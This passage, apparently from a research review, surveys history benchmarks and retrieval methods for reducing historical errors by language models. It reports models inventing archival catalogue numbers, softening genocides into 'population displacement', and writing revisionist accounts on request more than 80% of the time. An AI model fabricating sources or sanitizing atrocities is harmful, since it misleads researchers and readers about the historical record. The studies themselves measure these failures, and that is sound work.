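The exam papers and official answers are online, so the models may have seen them in training. Trzoss and colleagues point out that scores varied little from year to year, although the 2023 exam had been available the longest. This makes memorization a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out.

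On specialist questions, slightly older models from the same companies scored far lower. Gao and colleagues' test, ProHist-Bench, has 400 questions on the examinations that selected Chinese officials for more than 1,300 years. Historians wrote the questions and 10,891 marking criteria, such as facts that an answer should include. A judge model decides which criteria each answer meets and which penalties apply. The score, with a minimum of 0, is

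(points for criteria met − penalty points) / points available

Suppose a question is worth 40 points. An answer that earns 12 points and loses 2 for a false statement scores 10/40, or 25%. Of the 75 percentage points it misses, 70 come from omissions and 5 from the false statement.

Of the 400 questions, 360 ask for definitions, facts or historical reasoning. Qwen3-235B did best of the 18 models on these, scoring 28.1 out of 100. Gemini 3 Pro scored 26.7, GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning scored 14.1, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 13.0. Extended reasoning added 3 points for GPT-5.2 but almost nothing for Gemini 3 Pro or DeepSeek-V3.2.

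A model could score low even if most of what it wrote was true. Qwen3-235B met only a quarter of the criteria for organizing facts, by far the largest group, but its rate for every type of penalty was 4% or lower. Some weaker models had penalty rates of up to 29%. A different prompt doubled Claude Sonnet 4.5's score to 26.0, which suggests that the model had left out facts it knew.

The models did worst at combining different viewpoints, where most met between 2% and 12% of the criteria. Gao and colleagues interpret this as difficulty resolving conflicts between historical records. Only 97 criteria cover this skill, so the exact rates are uncertain.

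For the remaining 40 questions, the model must write an essay as a candidate in the imperial examinations would have. Qwen3-Max scored 87.1 on these. The essays follow strict rules of form, which models seem to handle better than obscure facts.

About 20 history professors and doctoral students also took part. The best models were competitive with them on reasoning questions and essays, but were much worse at defining terms and stating facts than historians with reference books. DeepSeek-R1, which judged the answers, agreed fairly well with historians' marking (a correlation of 0.77). It also took the test and came second on the 360 questions, so it may have favored its own answers.

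### Why the tests disagree

*Benchmarking as Source Criticism* (Hutchinson, 2026) compares five tests of historical skill to explain why models look like experts on some and not on others. Scores fall sharply when the questions are not in the training text, when they cover global rather than Western history, and when models have to write answers instead of choosing them.

The Polish and Chinese results came after Hutchinson's paper but mostly fit this pattern. The *matura* exams were already online, while historians wrote new questions for ProHist-Bench, all requiring written answers. HiST-LLM fits less well, since models did badly even though they only had to pick one of four answers. The breadth and obscurity of its subject probably mattered more than the format.

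Differences in scoring also matter. Most *matura* questions are worth one or two points, and a name or a few correct sentences can earn full marks. A ProHist-Bench answer has to meet an average of 27 criteria. A short, accurate answer could therefore get full marks on the *matura* and a very low score on ProHist-Bench.

Hutchinson concludes that models are good at recognizing patterns but cannot yet reason historically. Later evidence is mixed. Some models recognized the documents on the *matura* but could not put them in order, which supports this conclusion. However, models came closer to historians on the reasoning questions in ProHist-Bench than on its questions about terms and facts. The two tests may be measuring different skills that are both called reasoning, so neither settles whether models can reason like historians.

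### Contested events

Ortu and colleagues studied events that governments or political movements have misrepresented. Their test, HistoricalMisinfo, covers 500 events from 45 countries and regions in the twentieth and twenty-first centuries. For each event, the team wrote a factual account based on mainstream scholarship and a revisionist account based on a documented distortion. The test works as follows:

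1. A language model writes 11 prompts about each event, for 5,500 in total. They request different kinds of text, such as a textbook passage, a museum label or a social media post.
2. Five mid-sized models answer the prompts.
3. Three other models act as judges and compare each answer with the two accounts. If most of them do not place it closer to the factual account, it counts as non-factual.
4. The judges rate each non-factual answer from 1, for presenting the false account as truth, to 4, for being mostly factual with minor faults.
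5. The team repeats the test with prompts that request the false version, such as a post defending a country against "false accusations".

| Model | Non-factual, neutral prompt | Non-factual, false version requested |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 mini | 10.6% | 83.9% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 11.5% | 80.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.9% | 94.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 21.4% | 96.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 31.6% | 96.9% |

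With neutral prompts, the models rarely presented the false account as true. Even for Mistral 7B, only 4.2% of the ratings of non-factual answers fell in this category, or about 1.3% of all its answers.

The most common failure was sanitization, in which an answer mentions the event but removes or softens its worst facts, for example by describing a genocide as "population displacement during conflict". A reader who doesn't already know about the killings has no reason to suspect that anything is missing. Sanitization made up 54.5% of the ratings for GPT-4.1 mini's non-factual answers. Another common failure, especially for Grok 3 mini, was false balance, or treating the factual and false accounts as equally valid.

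Some answers that counted as non-factual had only small faults. The judges rated 16.2% of GPT-4.1 mini's and 24.8% of Qwen3-32B's "mostly factual", so the rates in the table overstate how often the models seriously misled readers.

Among the types of text, social media posts, museum labels, debate arguments and commemorative speeches had the highest non-factual rates, while fact checks, structured data records and textbook passages had the lowest. A 280-character post has little room for context. Debate prompts ask for opposing arguments, so a balanced answer may be following the instructions.

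Every model gave a false account of history more than 80% of the time when the prompt asked for one. This reflects the models' tendency to follow instructions more than a lack of knowledge, because the same models gave mostly factual accounts in response to neutral prompts. But someone who already believes a false account may well ask for it that way, and the model will probably supply it.

The non-factual rates for neutral prompts are uncertain. For Grok 3 mini, the rate ranged from 7.9% to 18.1% depending on the judge. When five people rated a sample of 30 answers, the judges' majority verdict matched theirs 86.2% of the time. The judges' error rate of about 14% is higher than the non-factual rates of the two best models, so mistakes by the judges could account for much of those rates.

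No professional historians helped choose the events or write the accounts. Of the events, 84.2% come from seven countries. Iran has the highest non-factual rate, but that rate is based on a single event. The study tested no frontier models, so it does not show how often the leading assistants distort contested history.

### References to archives

Historians rely heavily on unpublished documents, and chatbots invent references to those too. In December 2025 the International Committee of the Red Cross, which runs a widely used archive, warned researchers in its *Important notice* that chatbots may make up catalogue numbers, descriptions of documents and even whole platforms. Vergano's *AI Slop Is Spurring Record Requests for Imaginary Journals* gives the example of the International Humanitarian Digital Repository, which does not exist.

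The ICRC also warns that chatbots always produce an answer, even when the historical record contains no answer. Some newer models are exceptions, such as Claude Opus 4.8, which often declined to give a reference in Topaz and colleagues' biomedical tests. Those tests did not cover archival records, so they don't show whether the model would decline as often when asked about a missing letter.

The Library of Virginia estimates that chatbots write 15% of the reference questions it receives by email. Only some of these questions contain invented citations, so the figure is not a hallucination rate. Sarah Falls, who leads the library's work with researchers, told Vergano that staff find it much harder to prove that a unique record does not exist.

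Citations to unpublished archival documents are hard to verify because the indexes that citation verifiers search mostly cover published works. An unpublished letter usually has no formal title or DOI, and the only record of it may be in the catalogue of the archive that holds it. Archives use shelfmarks, codes that staff use to find a box, file or document, but numbering systems differ between archives, and a catalogue may describe a whole box without listing every document inside.

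Suppose a model cites a letter from a Lübeck merchant as "Trade Papers, box 14, item 22" in an archive. A search of Crossref will find nothing, whether or not the letter exists. The archive's catalogue may confirm that box 14 contains merchants' letters from the right decade, but someone may have to open the box to find out what item 22 is. If it is a receipt for salt, the model has given a real shelfmark to a letter that may never have existed.

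A reference may be real even if a search of the right catalogue fails to find it. The ICRC notes that the citation may be incomplete or that another institution may hold the document. It advises researchers to check a reference's administrative history, since archives can change how they organize and number their records. Archivists may also have removed the document from public access, according to the ICRC's *Digitization of archives*. The Library of Virginia plans to ask researchers whether a reference came from AI and expects to limit the time its staff spend verifying such requests.

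## Methods tried on historical questions

Most work on reducing hallucinations has dealt with science, medicine or law. Since 2025, several teams have adapted the same methods to history by training models on old texts, giving them tools for reading sources, or having them answer from digitized archives. Nearly all the teams measured whether a system found the right documents or gave the right answer. Only one team, working with Taiwanese archives, counted unsupported statements, and its best search method slightly increased the number per answer.

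### Training on old texts

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Kongzi*, trained two versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, with 0.5 and 7 billion parameters, to answer questions about Chinese history. The training had three stages:

1. The models continue pretraining on about 200 million tokens of historical texts, including the Twenty-Four Histories, the official histories of China's dynasties.
2. They learn from about a million questions and answers, some historical and some general, and then from 1,000 examples of step-by-step reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 wrote.
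3. Reinforcement learning on 3,000 examples rewards answers that match a reference.

To calculate the reward, software extracts the people, places, dates and relations from an answer and links them in a knowledge graph. It converts this graph and an expert-checked reference graph for the same material into vectors (lists of numbers). It then calculates their cosine similarity, which is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction. The full reward also covers logic, format and repetition.

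Suppose the reference contains three relations: Zhu Yuanzhang founded the Ming dynasty, Zhu Yuanzhang executed the general Lan Yu, and Zhang Liang advised Liu Bang, the founder of the Han dynasty. The model gets the first two right but writes that Zhang Liang advised Zhu Yuanzhang, who lived some 1,500 years later. In a simplified version of the calculation, each relation has its own place in the list, with a 1 if the graph contains it and a 0 if it doesn't:

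reference = (1, 1, 1, 0)

answer = (1, 1, 0, 1)

The graphs share two relations, and each list has a length of √3, so the similarity is 2/(√3 × √3) = 0.67. If the model had left out Zhang Liang, the similarity would be 2/(√2 × √3) = 0.82, so omitting a doubtful relation lowers the score less than getting it wrong. But if the model got all three relations right and added a true one missing from the reference, it would score 3/(√4 × √3) = 0.87, the same as if the addition were false. Kongzi's lists are more compact than these, so similar relations may have similar numbers, and a wrong name might lower the score less than in this example.

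Yang and colleagues tested the models on multiple-choice questions about Chinese history and on 300 questions with written answers. Three other models rated the historical accuracy of the written answers from 0 to 100. The table compares scores before and after reinforcement learning:

| Measure | 0.5 billion, before | 0.5 billion, after | 7 billion, before | 7 billion, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
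| Multiple-choice questions right | 59.4% | 71.2% | 87.6% | 90.4% |
| Accuracy rated by GPT-4o | 33.9 | 53.3 | 51.0 | 58.5 |
| Accuracy rated by Gemini 2.5 | 54.6 | 61.1 | 68.4 | 80.5 |
| Accuracy rated by Qwen-Max | 32.1 | 39.8 | 46.6 | 56.4 |

Reinforcement learning raised every score. The earlier stages greatly helped the smaller model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, which originally got only 29.4% of the multiple-choice questions right. They did almost nothing for the larger model, which started at 87.3%. Even after all the training, the larger model remained below DeepSeek-R1, at 92.9%.

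All three judges nevertheless rated the larger Kongzi model's written answers as more accurate than DeepSeek-R1's. The test may have favored Kongzi, because the 300 questions came from the same set of 1,300 as the reasoning examples used to train it. The judges also gave the same answers considerably different ratings. None of them counted false claims, and Yang and colleagues warn that higher ratings do not mean the answers contain no hallucinations.

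The study gives "Why did Zhu Yuanzhang kill Zhang Liang?" as an example of a misleading question. Kongzi replied that the two men lived in different periods, but DeepSeek-R1 and another reasoning model, QwQ, gave the same answer, so the example doesn't show that the training helped. Correcting a mistaken question is also easier than refusing the requests for false accounts in HistoricalMisinfo, because a refusal goes against the user's instructions. Kongzi's reward does not teach a model to refuse such requests.

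### Tools for reading sources

HistBench tests whether models can work with the sources historians often use, such as handwriting, old maps and texts in languages that few people read. History professors, students and research assistants wrote its 414 questions, which cover material in 29 languages. One question asks which papyrus a few lines of ancient Greek come from, and another asks how two people named in an early eighteenth-century deed from New England were related.

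*On Path to Multimodal Historical Reasoning* (Qiu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) describes HistAgent, a system that gives a model tools for answering historical questions. A manager program splits up a question and assigns the parts to specialized programs, which transcribe manuscripts, translate texts, search for matching images and look for scholarly literature. The literature search uses Google Books first, then Google Scholar, and the general web only if it needs more context.

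The version of *On Path to Multimodal Historical Reasoning* that appeared at the 2026 ICML conference has slightly different figures from the first one. The table uses the newer figures where available. The results for o3 and o4-mini come from the 2025 version:

| System | Right on first attempt | Right on at least one of two attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with web search | 18.6% | – |
| Open Deep Research with GPT-4o | 19.6% | 25.1% |
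| HistAgent with GPT-4o | 28.5% | 36.5% |
| o4-mini (high effort) with web search | 30.7% | – |
| o3 with web search | 32.4% | – |

Open Deep Research is a general research agent with a web browser and tools for images and files. HistAgent scored almost nine percentage points higher than it on the first attempt, which suggests that the specialized tools helped. However, o3 and o4-mini, using only web search, did better than HistAgent's first attempt. Qiu and colleagues describe HistAgent as matching or outperforming these models, which is true only if it gets two attempts. A user who receives two different answers still has to work out which one is right.

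The scores are low partly because of how the team chose the questions. They tested each question on existing models, including GPT-4o, and discarded it if more than two could solve it without the source material. The team's difficulty levels also don't match what models find difficult. For example, o3 got 43.4% of the questions at the hardest level right but only 18.1% of the basic ones, many of which ask for obscure facts.

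The comparison in the 2026 version still uses GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok 3, so it gives little evidence of how much the tools would help a current model. A model that reads manuscripts well by itself might gain less from separate transcription software but could make better use of the literature search. HistBench also gives credit only for right answers, so an invented papyrus number scores the same as an admission that the model cannot identify the text.

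### How scanning errors reach the answer

To search a scanned book, software must first convert the page images into text, a process called optical character recognition (OCR). Suppose a printed edition of a Lübeck merchant's accounts records a wage payment in 1481, but the software reads the year as 1431. The mistake can then spread:

- A keyword search for 1481 misses the page.
- If a different word brings up the page, the model repeats the wrong year and cites the correct page.
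- An automatic check compares the claim with the same faulty text and finds full support.

Readers can catch some transcription errors only by looking at the page image. If a name is misread, a database may record one person as two people or combine two people into one. HistAgent has a language model correct its transcriptions, which can fix obvious mistakes but could also replace a rare name with a common one.

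*HistoRAG* (Duan and Guo, 2026) is designed to keep track of doubtful transcriptions. The system answers teachers' questions from 36 scanned volumes of local history (13,970 pages) and from official lists of heritage sites and museum objects. As a model transcribes each page, the software records the probability of every token and calculates a confidence score for each line, which is the geometric mean of its token probabilities. For example, a line of four tokens with probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.50 and 0.99 has a confidence score of (0.99 × 0.98 × 0.50 × 0.99)^(1/4), or about 0.83.

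The system uses these scores in two ways. When it ranks passages, it multiplies each passage's search score by

0.5 + 0.5 × confidence^4

A passage with an average confidence of 0.99 keeps 98% of its score, while one with 0.80 keeps 70%. A badly scanned page therefore moves down the list but stays on it, which matters if it is the only source for an event.

The system also uses the confidence scores to determine whether two similar names belong to the same person. It merges a rare name into a common one if they differ by one character, the common name appears at least five times as often, and every line with the rare name has a confidence below 0.9. Names with different surnames always stay separate. The method cannot catch mistakes that the transcription model makes with high confidence, and Duan and Guo have not yet calibrated the scores against human transcriptions.

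The system sends each question to one or more of three stores: passages from the books, a database made from the official lists, and a knowledge graph. Duan and Guo tested it on 350 questions and compared it with a keyword search of the passages and with the same language model without retrieval:

| Type of question | No retrieval | Keyword search | HistoRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts and lists | 4.7% | 54.7% | 92.5% |
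| Single facts | 13.1% | 91.7% | 86.9% |
| Dates | 9.7% | 87.1% | 96.8% |
| Facts from two volumes | 4.4% | 29.4% | 48.5% |
| All | 8.6% | 68.0% | 82.0% |

Retrieval made a very large difference because the model had very little knowledge of the region. Most of HistoRAG's lead over keyword search comes from questions about counts and lists, which a database can calculate exactly. Keyword search did better on single facts, and the two methods differed by only three questions on dates.

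These results do not show how well the system handles scanning errors. A language model wrote the questions about facts and dates from the transcribed text, so an answer that repeated a misread year would count as correct. Comparing a sample of answers with the page images would show how many repeat such errors.

HistoRAG's prompt tells it to cite a volume and page, or one of the official lists, for every fact. It also tells the system to report disagreements between sources and to say when the evidence is insufficient. Duan and Guo did not measure how often the citations were right or how often the system declined to answer when it should have. The page references still help teachers go directly to the scan.

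Newer models still make mistakes with old printed pages. In a test by RISE, a research support service at the University of Basel, models extract authors, dates and other publication details from images of historical documents. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest score, 82.8, just ahead of GPT-6 Astra. Extraction errors could enter the catalogues from which software copies references.

### Finding sources in a noisy archive

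Bian, Puren and Cafiero (2026), in *TRACE*, describe a search system for French parliamentary debates and newspapers from 1887, whose scanned text contains many errors. It returns a ranked list of documents instead of an answer:

1. A model splits the question into smaller ones, each for a single part of the collection. It keeps names in their original language, because a translated name might not match the text.
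2. The software searches by keyword, by meaning and, where possible, by date, and combines the results.
3. The model accepts, rejects or holds each passage and gives a short reason for accepting one. It can then run more searches.
4. At the end of each smaller question, it reconsiders the passages on hold in light of everything else it has found.
5. Documents that it accepted for several of the smaller questions go to the top of the list.

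Combining keyword and semantic search is especially helpful for scanned documents, because semantic search can find a passage even if the scanning software garbled some of its words. Together they found 78.9% of the relevant documents in the system's first round of searches, compared with 70.1% for the better method alone.

Across 1,752 questions, TRACE placed an average of 85.6% of the relevant documents in its top ten, compared with 73.4% for semantic search and 64.3% for keyword search. It was barely better than semantic search on questions that needed one document (89.3% against 87.9%), but found more than twice as many of the relevant documents on questions that required comparing different sources (67.4% against 30.2%).

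When TRACE missed a relevant document, it had found and rejected the document in 36.8% of cases and failed to find it in 36.5%. It also accepted many documents that the benchmark did not list as relevant, so a historian would have some extra reading. Each question cost about $0.02 and took nearly three minutes of model time.

Bian and colleagues measured only the search results, not answers based on them. They have not yet tested whether the recorded reasons help historians check sources faster.

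Results are mixed on whether knowledge graphs help. Bian and colleagues found that two graph-based systems returned mostly the same documents as ordinary semantic search and did about equally well. They point out that scanning errors make it hard to extract names reliably. Duan and Guo found that removing the graph cut their system's accuracy on questions about two volumes from 48.5% to 26.5%. But they had created those questions by choosing passages that shared a name in the graph, which gave the graph an advantage.

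*Research on Graph-Retrieval Augmented Generation Based on Historical Text Knowledge Graphs* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) credits a graph built from early Chinese histories with alleviating hallucinations. In support, it reports that DeepSeek's F1 score, a combined measure of precision and recall, rose from 0.08 to 0.19 for extracting relations from old texts. This shows that the model identified relations somewhat better, but it doesn't show that the model made fewer false claims.

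### Words that change over time

A search can also miss sources because the words for a thing change over time. In *HistoRAG*, Kim-Baumann and Hiltmann (2026) describe a separate system, also called HistoRAG, that they built at Humboldt University in Berlin. It searches 102,189 articles published in the German news magazine *Der Spiegel* between 1950 and 1979. In the 1950s the magazine often called a computer an *Elektronenhirn* ("electronic brain"), but by the 1970s it used *Computer* and *EDV* (electronic data processing).

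When the researchers searched with terms from the 1970s, 72% of the 50 closest passages came from that decade and none came from the 1950s. Combining terms from all three decades still underrepresented 1950 to 1954, although it seemed to solve the problem. Those years make up 10.9% of the collection but only 4.2% of the results. A model that used these results might date the start of the public debate several years too late, even if it quoted every article correctly.

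The Humboldt system therefore samples by period and separates finding sources from interpreting them:

1. The historian describes a topic, and the software suggests related words that the magazine used.
2. The software divides the years into periods, such as five-year blocks, and takes the same number of passages from each.
3. A language model scores each passage from 1 to 10 using the historian's criteria and must explain its reasoning before giving the score.
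4. The historian decides which passages to keep.
5. Only then does the historian ask the model a question about the selected passages.

Sampling by period brings in passages that match the search less closely. Kim-Baumann and Hiltmann accept this because they consider a missed source worse than an irrelevant one, which the historian can discard. Different models ranked a set of 30 readers' letters in nearly the same order but used the scoring scale differently. One model never gave a score below 5, even to letters it described as irrelevant, so a fixed cutoff would select different sources depending on the model.

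The researchers also had newer models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1, summarize 65 readers' letters about computers and automation. They checked some of the claims against the original letters and found accurate quotations, including a detail about a raised glass that they had thought might be invented. But the models consistently misread the word *Rationalisierung* as meaning automation or job losses from technology, whereas readers in the 1950s would also have connected it with the rationalization movement in German industry before the Nazi period. The letters did not explain this association, so retrieval alone could not prevent the anachronism.

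Kim-Baumann and Hiltmann treat such summaries as proposals for a historian to test. One proposal was that readers' anxiety about automation rose sharply in 1964, earlier than existing scholarship suggests. The researchers did not calculate a hallucination rate or test the system with other historians, so it is unclear whether the extra steps reduce errors in finished work.

### Counting unsupported statements

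Lin, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *A Preliminary Study of RAG for Taiwanese Historical Archives*, did count such errors. They used seventeenth-century diaries from the Dutch colony at Fort Zeelandia and twentieth-century records of Taiwan's provincial council. History students wrote 173 questions about the diaries and 56 about the council, and marked the passages that contained the answers. GPT-4o then answered each question from five retrieved passages, with instructions to use nothing else and to say so if the passages did not help.

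For the council records, the team tested whether metadata would improve the search. Metadata are descriptive details about a document, such as its title, abstract, date and speakers. The software either added them to the text before searching or used them later to rerank the first 100 results. Gemini 2.5 Pro counted the supported facts in each answer and the statements that were unsupported or irrelevant. The table gives averages per answer for metadata about content, such as titles and abstracts, which helped most:

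| Method | Facts from the correct passage | Facts from other relevant passages | Unsupported or irrelevant statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| No metadata | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.25 |
| Metadata added before searching | 2.14 | 1.25 | 0.32 |
| Metadata added when reranking | 1.38 | 1.05 | 0.54 |
| Correct passages supplied | 3.70 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

Adding metadata before searching raised the share of correct passages in the top five from 21% to 48%, and the answers contained almost three times as many facts from them. The number of unsupported or irrelevant statements rose slightly, from 14 to 18 across the 56 answers, but their share of all counted statements fell from about 14% to 9% because the answers contained many more supported facts. Whether the method reduced hallucination depends on whether it is measured by the number of these statements or by their share, and a difference of four statements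 could easily be due to chance.

Supplying the correct passages reduced these statements much more, to four across the 56 answers. For the questions about the diaries, the average fell from 0.68 per answer with ordinary retrieval to 0.26 with the correct passages. Better search could therefore remove many of the errors, but GPT-4o still made some when given all the passages it needed.

Questions about time were the hardest. Answers to them averaged 0.96 unsupported or irrelevant statements and only 1.35 facts from the correct passages, compared with 2.98 such facts for all the diary questions. Lin and colleagues attribute this more to the model than to the search, because the model did much better on questions about several people or things even though the search found fewer of the right passages for those. But there were only 23 time questions, and an answer that consists of a date contains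 few facts. Duan and Guo's system got nearly all its date questions right, but it used a newer model and its answers were scored only as right or wrong, so the results are hard to compare.

Readers could easily miss some of the mistakes. In one answer, GPT-4o summarized the right record but attached the name of a council session from a different document. In another, it described council members' requests as measures the government had already taken. Lin and colleagues also suspect that it left violent details out of an answer about the Dutch colony, which would resemble the softened accounts in HistoricalMisinfo.
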